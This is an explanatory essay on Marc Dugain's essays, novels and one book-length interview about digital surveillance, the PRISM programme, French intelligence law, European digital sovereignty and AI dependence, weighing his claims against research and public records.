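# Marc Dugain's interviews on surveillance, technology giants, digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence

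## Who Marc Dugain is and what he has said in public

Marc Dugain is a French novelist and film director who has also written about the power of digital companies since 2016. He came to digital technology as an outsider, with a background in business and politics. Born in Senegal in 1957, he studied politics in Grenoble, worked in finance, founded a financial engineering company and taught financial engineering at a business school. He also ran an airline, according to the author biography printed with his novel *Transparence* (Gallimard, 2019).

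Dugain's first novel, *La chambre des officiers* (1998), draws on his grandfather's experience of the First World War, according to Europa Editions' author page, *Marc Dugain*. It won eighteen prizes and was adapted into a film in 2001. Several of his later books deal with people who hold power and keep secrets. *La malédiction d'Edgar* (2005) is about J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for almost half a century and collected files on American politicians, so Dugain had already written about surveillance before he took up digital surveillance. *Tsunami* (2023) follows a French president through a national crisis and a complicated love life. *Submersion* (April 2026) returns to the top of the French state. In his Atlantico review, *"Submersion" de Marc Dugain* (2026), François Duffour called Dugain a master of the historical and political novel.

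Dugain's co-author was the journalist Christophe Labbé, and the terms GAFA and "big data" recur in their work. GAFA is the usual French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon; GAFAM adds Microsoft. The meaning of "big data" varies more. It ordinarily means very large collections of records of what people do, which computers analyse to profile those people and predict their behaviour. The publisher's summary of the first essay uses the term for the companies themselves, describing "the big data" as able to spy, make deals and have ambitions. Asmaa Ramadan, who reviewed the Arabic translation in *The Book "The Hidden Dictatorship"* (2019), reports a definition closer to the usual one, in which big data is the traces that people leave on services such as Google, Facebook and Twitter, which then pass to intelligence agencies and commercial firms. Readers of Dugain therefore have to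 check each time whether he means the records or the companies that own them.

### The two essays

The first essay, *L'homme nu* (2016), or "The Naked Man", is subtitled "the invisible dictatorship of digital technology". According to the summary of the 2017 paperback, the book argues that the digital giants collect billions of pieces of data about people's lives through the internet, smartphones and connected objects. It claims that these companies have a "secret pact" with the most formidable intelligence apparatus on the planet, meaning that of the United States. Together, it argues, they are producing a new kind of power that regards democracy as obsolete and wants to remake humanity. The summary calls the result "Big Mother", a play on Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *1984*. The name suggests control through care and comfort rather than fear.

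In the examples Ramadan picks out from the essay, people themselves hand over information about what they buy or think of buying, their moods, their political opinions and their taste in music. According to the essay, the companies then want more of each person's time. They treat sleep as dead time because a sleeping user earns them nothing, and they want people to live longer because longer lives mean more consumption. These claims about motive are much harder to establish than the claim that the companies collect a great deal of data.

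*L'homme sans contact* (2022), "The Man Without Contact", starts from the upheaval of daily life in the years of the Covid lockdowns. The publisher describes this upheaval as lasting and as a windfall for GAFAM. Remote work, dating apps, contactless payment and driverless cars all remove occasions for people to meet. Dugain and Labbé foresee a society in which everything is done to avoid contact, and in which people who never have to deal with anyone different from themselves may sink into a "delirious solitude" inside the metaverse, the shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting. The publisher adds that politicians leave all this out of their programmes.

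The second essay still covers surveillance, since personal data still goes to whoever will pay for it, but the main harm is now isolation. It also covers more actors. A library summary of the book mentions cyberwar and sets the digital threat beside the policies of authoritarian states such as Russia, whereas the summary of *L'homme nu* centres on a single alliance between American companies and American intelligence. The library summary still describes a civilisation on an increasingly dictatorial path, one that rests on the growing scarcity of human contact.

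### The interviews

The only interview with Dugain on these subjects that is easy to trace is *L'orgie capitaliste* ("The Capitalist Orgy", 2024), a book-length conversation with Adrien Rivierre that runs to 213 pages. The table lists it with his other works on digital power.

| Date | Title and publisher | Kind of text | Main subject | Whose voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, paperback 2017 | *L'homme nu* (Plon and Robert Laffont; Pocket) | Essay | Data collection, intelligence agencies, democracy | Dugain and Labbé |
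| 2019 | *Transparence* (Gallimard) | Novel | A digital company that plans to sell immortality | Characters invented by Dugain |
| November 2022 | *L'homme sans contact* (L'Observatoire) | Essay | Loss of human contact, GAFAM, personal data | Dugain and Labbé |
| February 2024 | *L'orgie capitaliste* (Allary) | Interview, full text in print | Consumerism, belief in progress, ecology, digital surveillance | Dugain, questioned by Rivierre |

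General web searches bring up no radio, television or newspaper interviews about either essay, *Transparence* or his later novels. Some very probably exist, because well-known French novelists usually promote new books on the air and in the press. The archives of France Inter, France Culture, *Le Figaro* or *Le Point* would be the places to look. Without those interviews, we can follow the general direction of his argument from 2016 to 2024, but we can't date a change of mind to a particular year or quote him answering a critic.

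Allary, the publisher, advertises Dugain's 2024 book, a conversation with Rivierre, as the first time he has shared his firm convictions about the age. The claim is odd, given his two earlier polemical essays, but it makes more sense if it refers to Dugain's views alone. Labbé contributed to both essays, and nothing marks which of the two men supplied a given argument. The 2024 book is therefore better evidence of Dugain's own opinions. Unlike the usual promotional interview, it also wasn't arranged to sell a different book.

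Digital surveillance is only one of the book's subjects. The publisher's description lists it after a "consumerist dictatorship", the libertarian faith in progress and ecological disaster, which suggests that by 2024 Dugain saw the technology companies as part of a wider complaint about capitalism. "Dictatorship" here refers to consumption, whereas in 2016 it referred to digital technology. But publishers write such descriptions to attract buyers, so the change in wording is weak evidence of a change in his views.

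In the book, Rivierre and Dugain also discuss how he dismantles official accounts of events while keeping conspiracy theories at a distance. Where he draws that line affects how far to trust the rest of the book, particularly a claim such as a "secret pact" between companies and spies.

The novels need even more caution. *Transparence* shows which possibilities interested Dugain in 2019, but a character's enthusiasm for a technology, or horror at it, need not be his. A novelist can also describe a future vividly without thinking it likely. Dugain's publishers tend to blur these differences. Gallimard presented *Transparence* as a book that unveils tomorrow's world, and the press sheet for *Submersion* (2026) describes a novel in which "everything could be true". Dugain presents claims about the world as his own only in the essays and the interview.

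## The argument that platforms and intelligence agencies threaten democracy

*L'homme nu* (2016) argues that digital companies and intelligence agencies together endanger democracy. Its argument has four steps. Platforms collect enough data to know people and predict what they will do. They share that data with American intelligence agencies because both sides gain. People accept this because the services are convenient. A society without privacy then loses something that democracy needs. This argument comes from the book rather than from an interview, so it is as much Labbé's as Dugain's.

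The essay had a warm reception. According to the library record for Dugain and Labbé's 2017 paperback, it won an economics book prize from lycée pupils. The publisher printed praise from *Le Figaro littéraire*, which called it a "black book" of the digital revolution, and from *Le Point*, Labbé's employer, which said readers would never look at their iPhones the same way again. Ramadan, whose review gives the fullest account of the argument, approves of it and doesn't question its figures. No named critic seems to have answered the book directly, so the best tests of it come from public records and research on other questions.

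### What platforms know about people

Dugain and Labbé tell a story, repeated by Ramadan, about Yannick Bolloré, the head of the French advertising group Havas. Bolloré flew to San Francisco to meet executives at Google. When he switched on his phone at the airport, a message offered him 15% off salmon sushi, his favourite dish, at a Japanese restaurant. He asked the Google executives who was behind the advertisement, and they said Google was.

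The story is weak evidence. Many travellers like salmon sushi, nobody counts the messages that are wrong, and Google had good reason to impress the head of a large advertising group. Even if it is true, the story shows only that a company can learn someone's tastes and location. Predicting how that person will vote, or whether they will join a protest, is much harder.

The essay's main statistic has a different problem, which is that it is hard to know what it measures. Ramadan reports the essay's claim that companies such as Facebook, Google and Apple own 80% of humanity's digital information, described as a new black gold. If the 80% refers to volume, most of it is video, and a large collection of holiday films reveals less about a person than a short list of web searches.

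Better evidence supports the claim that companies can work out private facts from ordinary traces. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. Their model could tell a Democrat from a Republican in 85% of cases. The volunteers didn't have to mention politics, since a taste for certain music or brands was enough.

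Predicting what will happen to someone is much harder. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about several thousand American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades at fifteen. The best models predicted poorly and barely beat a simple formula that used four facts. The data came from surveys, though, and a platform that logs what someone does every minute may well do better at predicting their next click.

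The evidence that targeted adverts change behaviour is mixed. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) matched the wording of Facebook adverts to viewers' personalities and found that this brought up to 50% more purchases. Critics replied that the groups were not comparable, because Facebook's software helps determine who sees each advert. Political adverts seem to persuade less. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 49 political adverts and found small effects that hardly varied between kinds of viewer, which suggests that profiling voters would do little to help a campaign persuade them.

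Chatbots change this picture less than one might expect. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The models shifted opinions, but tailoring their arguments to the individual added little to the effect, while filling them with information added much more.

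The companies know a great deal about people, but the essay overstates how well they can steer their behaviour. This weakens the wider argument less than it might seem, because a police service that can read a dissident's messages doesn't need to predict what she will do.

### The "secret pact" with American intelligence

In the summary of the first edition, Dugain and Labbé present the "secret pact" as fact. The paperback summary puts the words in quotation marks, which may be a slight retreat or just an editor's habit. Ramadan adds that, in Dugain and Labbé's account, the two sides drew together by making the fight against terrorism a joint cause, and used it to extend their privileges and their ability to watch users.

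We can check much of this, because Edward Snowden gave journalists thousands of secret documents in 2013. Snowden had worked on computer systems for the CIA in Geneva and then for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Japan. According to a review of his memoir in La Vie des idées (2020), he grasped the scale of the surveillance while working in Japan.

The documents included slides about PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats, photographs and files from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of these companies. The companies denied giving the government direct access, and several said they had never heard of PRISM.

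The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US watchdog, described the programme in detail in 2014, and its account is closer to the denials than to the slide. The legal basis is Section 702, which Congress added to the foreign intelligence surveillance law in 2008. It lets the government target foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each one. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence they want, and a secret court reviews the certifications and the rules for handling the data. NSA analysts then choose "selectors", such as email addresses. The government sends these to the company, which must hand over the communications to and from them.

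This collection is targeted, but on a very large scale. The US government counted about 89,000 targets in 2013 and more than 268,000 in 2023. Many more people's messages end up in the files, because the files include messages from anyone who wrote to a target, including Americans.

Dugain and Labbé are right that data passes from the platforms to the agencies. But the word "pact" is doubtful, because it implies that both sides chose the arrangement, and the law compels the companies to comply. Yahoo fought an earlier version of these orders in the secret court in 2007 and 2008, and lost after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The *Washington Post* also reported in October 2013 that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, which the agencies would have had less reason to do if the companies had been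 willing partners.

Some evidence points towards a willing partnership. In July 2013 the *Guardian* reported, from Snowden's documents, that Microsoft had helped American intelligence agencies keep reading Outlook messages after it added encryption. The agencies also buy data from commercial brokers, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report it declassified in 2023. These purchases require neither a court order nor a secret agreement. They follow from the business that the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. The introduction to an interview excerpted by Amnesty International (2021) describes it as a stage of capitalism in which personal data becomes goods for sale.

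A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend, namely that companies collect data for their own reasons and its existence is enough to attract the state, without any conspiracy. *Seeing like big tech*, a study of platforms and security agencies, describes companies that systematically collect and analyse behavioural data as having an "irresistible appeal" for officials who must control communications. Benoît Thieulin made a similar point in *Interview with Benoît Thieulin in Mediapart*, published by CNNum, the French advisory council on digital policy. He observed that even Stalin lacked the equipment to read the post of 200 million Soviet citizens, whereas the NSA can potentially spy on more than a billion people because it draws on the data they leave on the platforms every day.

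*L'homme nu* appeared in 2016, the same year that Apple and the FBI fought in court over a locked iPhone. In December 2015 a married couple had killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated guesses at its passcode. Apple refused, arguing that the same tool would endanger every other iPhone. Google, Facebook and Microsoft backed it in court. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because someone else had unlocked the phone.

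This is hard to reconcile with a firm alliance, but it doesn't refute the whole claim. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it can sell privacy in a way that an advertising company can't. The FBI was also investigating a crime, whereas PRISM gathers foreign intelligence. And Apple had already given investigators the phone's backups from its servers. The companies seem to hand over what they hold when the law requires it, and to fight when an order threatens the product they sell. Dugain and Labbé could fairly reply that the public sees these fights but rarely sees the cases in which companies comply.

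### Why people consent

Ramadan calls the comfortable submission that "Big Mother" suggests soft slavery. She sees a difference from Orwell's *1984* in that we know someone is watching and have surrendered to it completely. Said Bengrad, the Moroccan translator of the Arabic edition, goes further in his preface. Drawing on the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, he argues that people now understand their real lives only through the virtual world, which estranges them from themselves and from reality.

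Surveys suggest a less contented public. For *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper (2015) asked about 1,500 American adults whether a discount made it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. Nine in ten said it did not. More than half wanted control over what companies learned about them but believed they had already lost it. The researchers called this resignation. It looks like consent because resigned people also click "accept".

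If that is right, Dugain and Labbé have misjudged why people comply, but their political argument becomes stronger. People are entitled to accept a bargain for the sake of convenience, but it is harder to defend an arrangement that most of them dislike and see no way to change. Ramadan cites the American media critic Herbert Schiller, who argued in *The Mind Managers* that an abundance of media channels makes choice look free while offering little real variety. Someone choosing between two free email services that both collect data is in much the same position.

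People can leave digital platforms, but they lose something by doing so. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The typical user wanted about $100 to do it. Those who left became slightly happier and knew less about the news, and they used Facebook less even after the payments stopped. Giving up smartphones and email altogether is harder than leaving one social network, because a person without them may struggle to keep a job or deal with a bank.

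### Whether "dictatorship" is the right word

Besides the charge that the digital giants regard democracy as obsolete, the first edition's summary warns that control over our lives is passing to a new world oligarchy, and that we may end up "without memory, programmed, under surveillance". One part of the argument concerns the effect of surveillance on citizens. People who think the state can see what they read may stop reading about awkward subjects, and an opposition that can't meet or talk unobserved is easy to defeat. The other part concerns money and influence. Ramadan reports the authors' view that the companies want to use their media, political and economic power to control the American political class, which would empty American democracy of its substance.

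Some evidence supports the first strand. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked the readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism and found that it fell abruptly after the Snowden disclosures in June 2013. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, so this looks like self-censorship, although changes in the news may account for part of the drop. The strand about influence depends much less on surveillance, because a very rich industry can lobby and fund campaigns without knowing people's personal tastes.

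Neither strand amounts to a dictatorship in the ordinary sense. A dictatorship has a ruler, and opponents can't remove him or appeal to an independent judge. In an interview with Books and Ideas (2016), the historian Sophie Cœuré described how Soviet surveillance began with suspect groups, such as the children of nobles and priests, and eventually concerned everybody. It relied on vast networks of informers and reached its height with the Stasi in East Germany. She said the legal framework and the separation of powers were among the features that set such systems apart. American courts, by contrast, can rule against the NSA. In May 2015 an appeals court found that its bulk collection of phone records, which Snowden had also exposed, went beyond the law, and Congress voted to end it a month later.

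Dugain and Labbé can reasonably reply that power can be oppressive without belonging to a single ruler. Éric Sadin makes this point in the title "Big Brother does not exist, he is everywhere", listed in *Tous les articles par Sadin Eric*, the journal *Multitudes*' page of his articles. Sadin traces modern surveillance to technical systems, a political climate that gives data strategic value, and marketing that tracks and predicts what consumers will do. In *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville feared a mild and provident power that would look after citizens' pleasures and keep them in permanent childhood, which is very close to "Big Mother". The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. An archive of everyone's communications gives the same kind of power to whoever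 controls it next.

Judges also can't do much about surveillance that nobody knows of. The court ruling on phone records came only after Snowden broke the law to reveal the programme.

All this justifies alarm, but "oligarchy", the word in the first edition's summary, describes the situation better than "dictatorship" because it allows for several rival holders of power, and for companies and governments that sometimes take each other to court.

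### Surveillance by the French state

The summaries of *L'homme nu* and Ramadan's review mention only American agencies, and no traceable statement by Dugain outside his fiction deals with French ones. This is surprising because Labbé had co-written *L'espion du président* (2012), an investigation of France's domestic intelligence service under President Nicolas Sarkozy, and Dugain's novel *L'emprise* (2014) is full of French spies and politicians. France had also just rewritten its surveillance law.

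The Intelligence Act of 24 July 2015 followed the terrorist attacks in Paris that January. It lists the reasons the intelligence services may spy on people, including terrorism and France's major economic and foreign policy interests, and the methods they may use, from phone tapping to devices that imitate mobile phone masts. The most contested method was the automated analysis of connection data to pick out possible terrorists, which critics called "black boxes". The prime minister authorises each operation after hearing from an oversight commission, the CNCTR, and no judge has to approve it beforehand.

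Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the commission and then to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. But the court tells them only whether it found something illegal, so a person under lawful surveillance never finds out. In a 2017 study, the CNCTR described the question of informing people afterwards as a delicate balance between secrecy and fundamental rights.

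The powers have grown since. Parliament made the black boxes permanent in 2021 and extended them to web addresses. In 2024 it also let the services use them against foreign interference, on a trial basis until 2028. Bigo (2020), a security scholar, noticed the same paradox in several European countries after the Snowden disclosures. Governments accepted the need for oversight but gave their secret services more staff, technology and legal powers than they had before 2013. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group founded in 2008, described a "dramatic" surge in state power as part of a movement already under way for years. Ballast quotes the passage, which dates from August 2021, when the government was introducing its Covid health pass.

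The French data protection authority partly shares Dugain's view of surveillance. CNIL (2025) argues that by 2024 we had left the world of *1984*, because a multitude of "little brothers" had joined Big Brother. It describes companies collecting traces for profit and citizens watching one another, all of which feeds state surveillance and gives states unprecedented power to intrude on private life. The authority differs from Dugain and Labbé over the remedy. It maintains that the 2015 law, together with its own supervision and the CNCTR's, keeps a balance between security and freedom. It is not a neutral judge of this, since it is one of the supervisors.

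The courts have a mixed record on limiting surveillance. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, that states may not make telecoms companies routinely keep everyone's connection data. It allowed an exception for serious threats to national security. Six months later the Conseil d'État found that France faced such a threat, and most of the retention continued. Parliament has sometimes resisted surveillance more firmly. In March 2025 the National Assembly rejected a proposal in a drug trafficking bill that would have forced encrypted messaging services to give the authorities access to users' messages.

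## European digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the European Union, to control the data, infrastructure and software it depends on. The subject follows from Dugain's argument about platforms and spies, since a European government that keeps its files with American companies is exposed in much the same way as those companies' individual users. But he does not discuss Europe's dependence in any traceable interview, or propose a remedy, whether regulation, taxes, break-ups, European alternatives or personal abstention.

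In November 2022, the publisher of *L'homme sans contact* complained that politicians leave the digital upheaval out of their programmes. The complaint was unfair even then, because Emmanuel Macron had campaigned that spring for a "European metaverse" and the EU adopted two major laws on platforms that autumn. Politicians have often discussed the subject since. The Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du mardi 04 mars 2025* (2025) records a debate on AI strategy for France and Europe, and its *Compte rendu* covers a later round table, held as part of a full inquiry into France's digital dependence and the risks to its independence.

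In an interview with Souveraine Tech, the Socialist politician Alexandre Ouizille complained, more fairly, that Macron was very emphatic about Europe's digital sovereignty but that the results had not matched the hopes he raised.

### Why a server in France isn't enough

Suppose a French public body stores patients' records with an American cloud company in a data centre near Paris. An American prosecutor investigating a fraud wants some of those records. The obvious route is to ask the French authorities for help under a treaty, which can take months.

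In 2013, American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. The prosecutor in the example can therefore get a warrant from an American judge by showing probable cause and serve it on the company in the United States, without having to tell the French government or the hospital.

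The company then faces two conflicting laws. Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if it is based on an international agreement. The CLOUD Act gives companies a special procedure for contesting such orders, but only when the other country has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. The EU opened negotiations in 2019 and still had no agreement at the end of 2025. Without one, the company can only ask an American judge to take French law into account.

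The Act is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. It doesn't let prosecutors search a whole database indiscriminately, and it is separate from the intelligence law behind PRISM. Encryption also helps if the hospital alone holds the keys, because the company can then hand over only encrypted files. But to analyse its records in the cloud, the hospital usually has to decrypt them there.

France has had a similar case. In 2019 it created the Health Data Hub, a platform that gives researchers access to medical data, and chose Microsoft to host it. In October 2020 an urgent applications judge at the Conseil d'État accepted that American authorities might ask Microsoft for the data, but let the contract continue with extra precautions. The following month, the health minister promised to find another host within two years. In December 2023 the CNIL still allowed Microsoft to host a new collection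 of hospital records, but regretted that no European supplier could meet the Hub's needs. The government did not open a tender for a replacement host for the main health database until July 2025.

In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. The legal exposure is real, but nobody has shown that an American prosecutor has ever used it against a French public body.

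In 2016 Dugain and Labbé worried about what American companies learn about people, and said less about what happens when those companies have to stop serving a customer. A sudden loss of service may be the more serious danger. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court as a whole. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

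### The remedies Europe has tried

The EU has relied more on regulation than on any other remedy. Ouizille called its legal protection of personal data the only small source of satisfaction in the field. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. Two months later, the European Commission approved a new arrangement that made such transfers legal again. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who later chaired the National Assembly's inquiry, challenged the arrangement in court and lost in September 2025. Fines can change how a company handles data, but they do not reduce its customers' dependence on it.

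Taxation has a similar limit. In 2019, France adopted a "GAFA tax" of 3% on large digital companies' turnover in the country. Souveraine Tech's interview with Ouizille puts the expected yield for 2024 at about €800 million, and he considers it a small success. But Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by the same 3%, so they bore part of the cost. The United States also threatened tariffs on French goods, and France suspended collection for most of 2020.

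Breaking up the companies would go further, but competition law is poorly suited to them because regulators have traditionally looked for harm in higher prices. In an interview in *Concurrence et numérique* (Dardayrol and Mantienne, 2019), Bernard Benhamou, head of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, pointed out that price no longer works as a "compass" when most services are free. European regulators have since found other ways to measure harm. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services and suggested that it might have to sell part of that business. Google offered changes that did not include a sale. American courts have the clearest power to split American companies, but in September 2025 a judge in Washington declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

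Dardayrol and Mantienne asked Benhamou about Edward Snowden's claim that GAFA dominate only because there are no other solutions. Benhamou called the claim both true and false, and the market figures fit his answer. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European companies held about 15% of Europe's cloud market, down from 29% in 2017. European alternatives existed, but most customers chose American companies because they offered more services and could spend far more on new ones.

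France has tried to get around this with a security label, SecNumCloud, whose current rules require protection from non-European law and limit foreign shareholdings. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, earned the label in December 2025 for a service that runs on Google's technology. An American warrant served on Google should not reach data that only S3NS can open, but S3NS still needs Google's updates. The title of Jean-Paul Smets's article in a 2023 issue of Annales des Mines on digital sovereignty sums up the difficulty: "Digital trust or autonomy, one must choose". The label offers trust, but autonomy would mean being able to keep the service running if Google stopped cooperating.

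Avoiding digital services does very little for digital sovereignty. The national health insurance database covers nearly everyone in France, including people who have never owned a smartphone. A reader persuaded by *L'homme nu* to delete every account still has no say over which company hosts the hospital's records. An argument that dwells on what individuals give away is therefore weak on sovereignty, because individuals could never withhold much of the most sensitive data.

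### AI and the dependence it adds

AI makes each of these remedies harder, because it requires chips and data centres on a scale that few companies can afford. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and announced a plan to become an "AI continent" in 2025. La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) welcomes attempts to protect European sovereignty but doubts the larger ambition, describing the American lead as a whole system too deeply rooted for others to catch up. The position in December 2026 supports that judgement, since the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese.

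A downloadable model reduces one kind of dependence. A French ministry can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending data to China, and nobody can switch it off from abroad. The ministry would still need American-designed chips, and it could not easily tell what the developers had trained the model to say about Taiwan.

France's main hope is Mistral AI, founded in 2023. Its history shows how two of the remedies, regulating powerful AI companies and building a national one, can conflict. Cédric O, minister for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, as Latombe reminded him at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale. During 2023, O warned that the AI Act would stifle European companies. In November of that year, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for the most general models. A government that wants both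 remedies will be tempted to regulate its own company leniently. Mistral then signed a distribution deal with Microsoft in February 2024, so even the European alternative reached some of its customers through an American cloud.

Latombe asked O how far the spread of AI might deepen Europe's existing dependence. A witness at another hearing of the Assemblée nationale warned that once AI becomes central to a business, its supplier can adjust prices to take more of the profit. The witness added that some French firms are already turning into subcontractors for industries whose value lies in digital technology. The prediction about prices depends on the number of suppliers, since French firms would have much more bargaining power with three or four AI companies competing on price than with only one.

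### What Dugain has said about AI

There is no traceable statement by Dugain on AI from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *L'orgie capitaliste* (2024), in which Rivierre questions him at length about technology, is the most likely place to find one, but the publisher describes its digital theme as surveillance. Evidence of his views on AI therefore has to come from earlier books, mostly from their passages on data.

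In *L'homme nu*, what we would now call AI makes surveillance useful. Ramadan describes a loop in which companies use what people reveal to get them to reveal still more. A person can't read a billion messages, so this loop depends on software that finds patterns in them. The essay came out in 2016, before chatbots could hold a conversation. Language models have since strengthened its argument about software reading messages, because they can summarise a suspect's correspondence as well as search it for keywords.

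#### *Transparence* and digital immortality

Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Dugain wrote about it in his novel *Transparence* (2019). According to Gallimard's summary, the novel is set in the late 2060s. The Icelandic police accuse the French head of a personal data company, also called Transparence, of arranging her own murder. Her company is about to sell a programme called Endless, which transplants the human soul into an artificial body.

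The novel gives surveillance a new purpose. A company that records someone's whole life to sell them things could also use those records to build a copy of them, so a customer who hopes to live for ever has a reason to hide nothing. The bargain is the same as in *L'homme nu*, but the reward is far bigger. The novel also echoes the essay's claim about why digital companies want people to live longer.

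There are two doubts about the technology. The first is whether anyone could make the copy. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't record everything a neuron does. The second is whether the customer would survive even if the copy were perfect. If the company made it while the customer was still alive, two people would have the same memories, and the original would still die. A philosopher who thinks survival consists in the continuation of memories and character may accept the copy as good enough, but someone who thinks it requires the same living body won't.

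It is too early to test the novel's late 2060s setting as a forecast, but a crude imitation of Endless already exists. In 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported on Joshua Barbeau, who used old messages from his dead fiancée to make a chatbot that wrote like her. He found it moving even though he knew it wasn't her. Companies now sell similar services, which offer comfort to the bereaved without promising that the dead will survive. This suggests that digital immortality may find a market even if the technology doesn't work.

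#### Automation, isolation and war

*L'homme sans contact* appeared in the same month as ChatGPT, so Dugain and Labbé wrote it before the chatbot was released. Their main fear is that technology will remove the need to deal with other people, and this includes several forecasts that we can now check.

The forecast about the metaverse has proved the least accurate. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost more than $17 billion in 2024, and in January 2026 the company began cutting over a thousand jobs there. Remote work lasted but stopped growing. Cevat Giray Aksoy and colleagues (2025) surveyed graduates in 40 countries and found that they worked from home 1.6 days a week in 2022 and about 1.3 in 2024 and early 2025. Tinder has been losing paying users for several years. People seem to have kept mainly the convenient parts of lockdown life.

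The essay's argument seems stronger when applied to today's chatbots, which did not exist when it was written. A chatbot can hold a conversation, so it is a more plausible substitute for company than a headset. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. This doesn't prove that chatbots isolate people, because lonely people may use them more.

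Dugain and Labbé worry about lost human contact at least as much as lost jobs. The witness who told the Assemblée nationale about subcontractors described something close to this fear. The witness said that Deliveroo riders no longer meet colleagues or managers, take instructions from an algorithm all day, and saw their hourly pay fall by 35% in two years. The witness added that we are all on the way to becoming Deliveroo riders. That is an exaggeration, since nurses and teachers still work among people, but employment figures do miss this harm because they count a rider managed by an algorithm as having work.

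In March 2025, associations of French authors and publishers sued Meta for using books to train its AI without permission. Dugain has made no traceable statement on the matter, which is surprising given that he has written some of the best-known French novels of the past thirty years.

Cyberwar, which the essay also covers, played a part in Ukraine. Russia opened its invasion in February 2022 with a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat. The attack also cut the remote link to thousands of German wind turbines. Artillery and drones have mattered much more since. The war also gave Dugain and Labbé a better example of private power than any in the summaries of their books. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A businessman made that decision, and Ukraine had no other supplier.

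In all these works, the danger comes from the people who own the technology. No traceable source records Dugain saying that an AI system could escape human control, and he has stated no view on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His argument would still hold if that problem were completely solved, because an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would serve the oligarchy described in *L'homme nu*.
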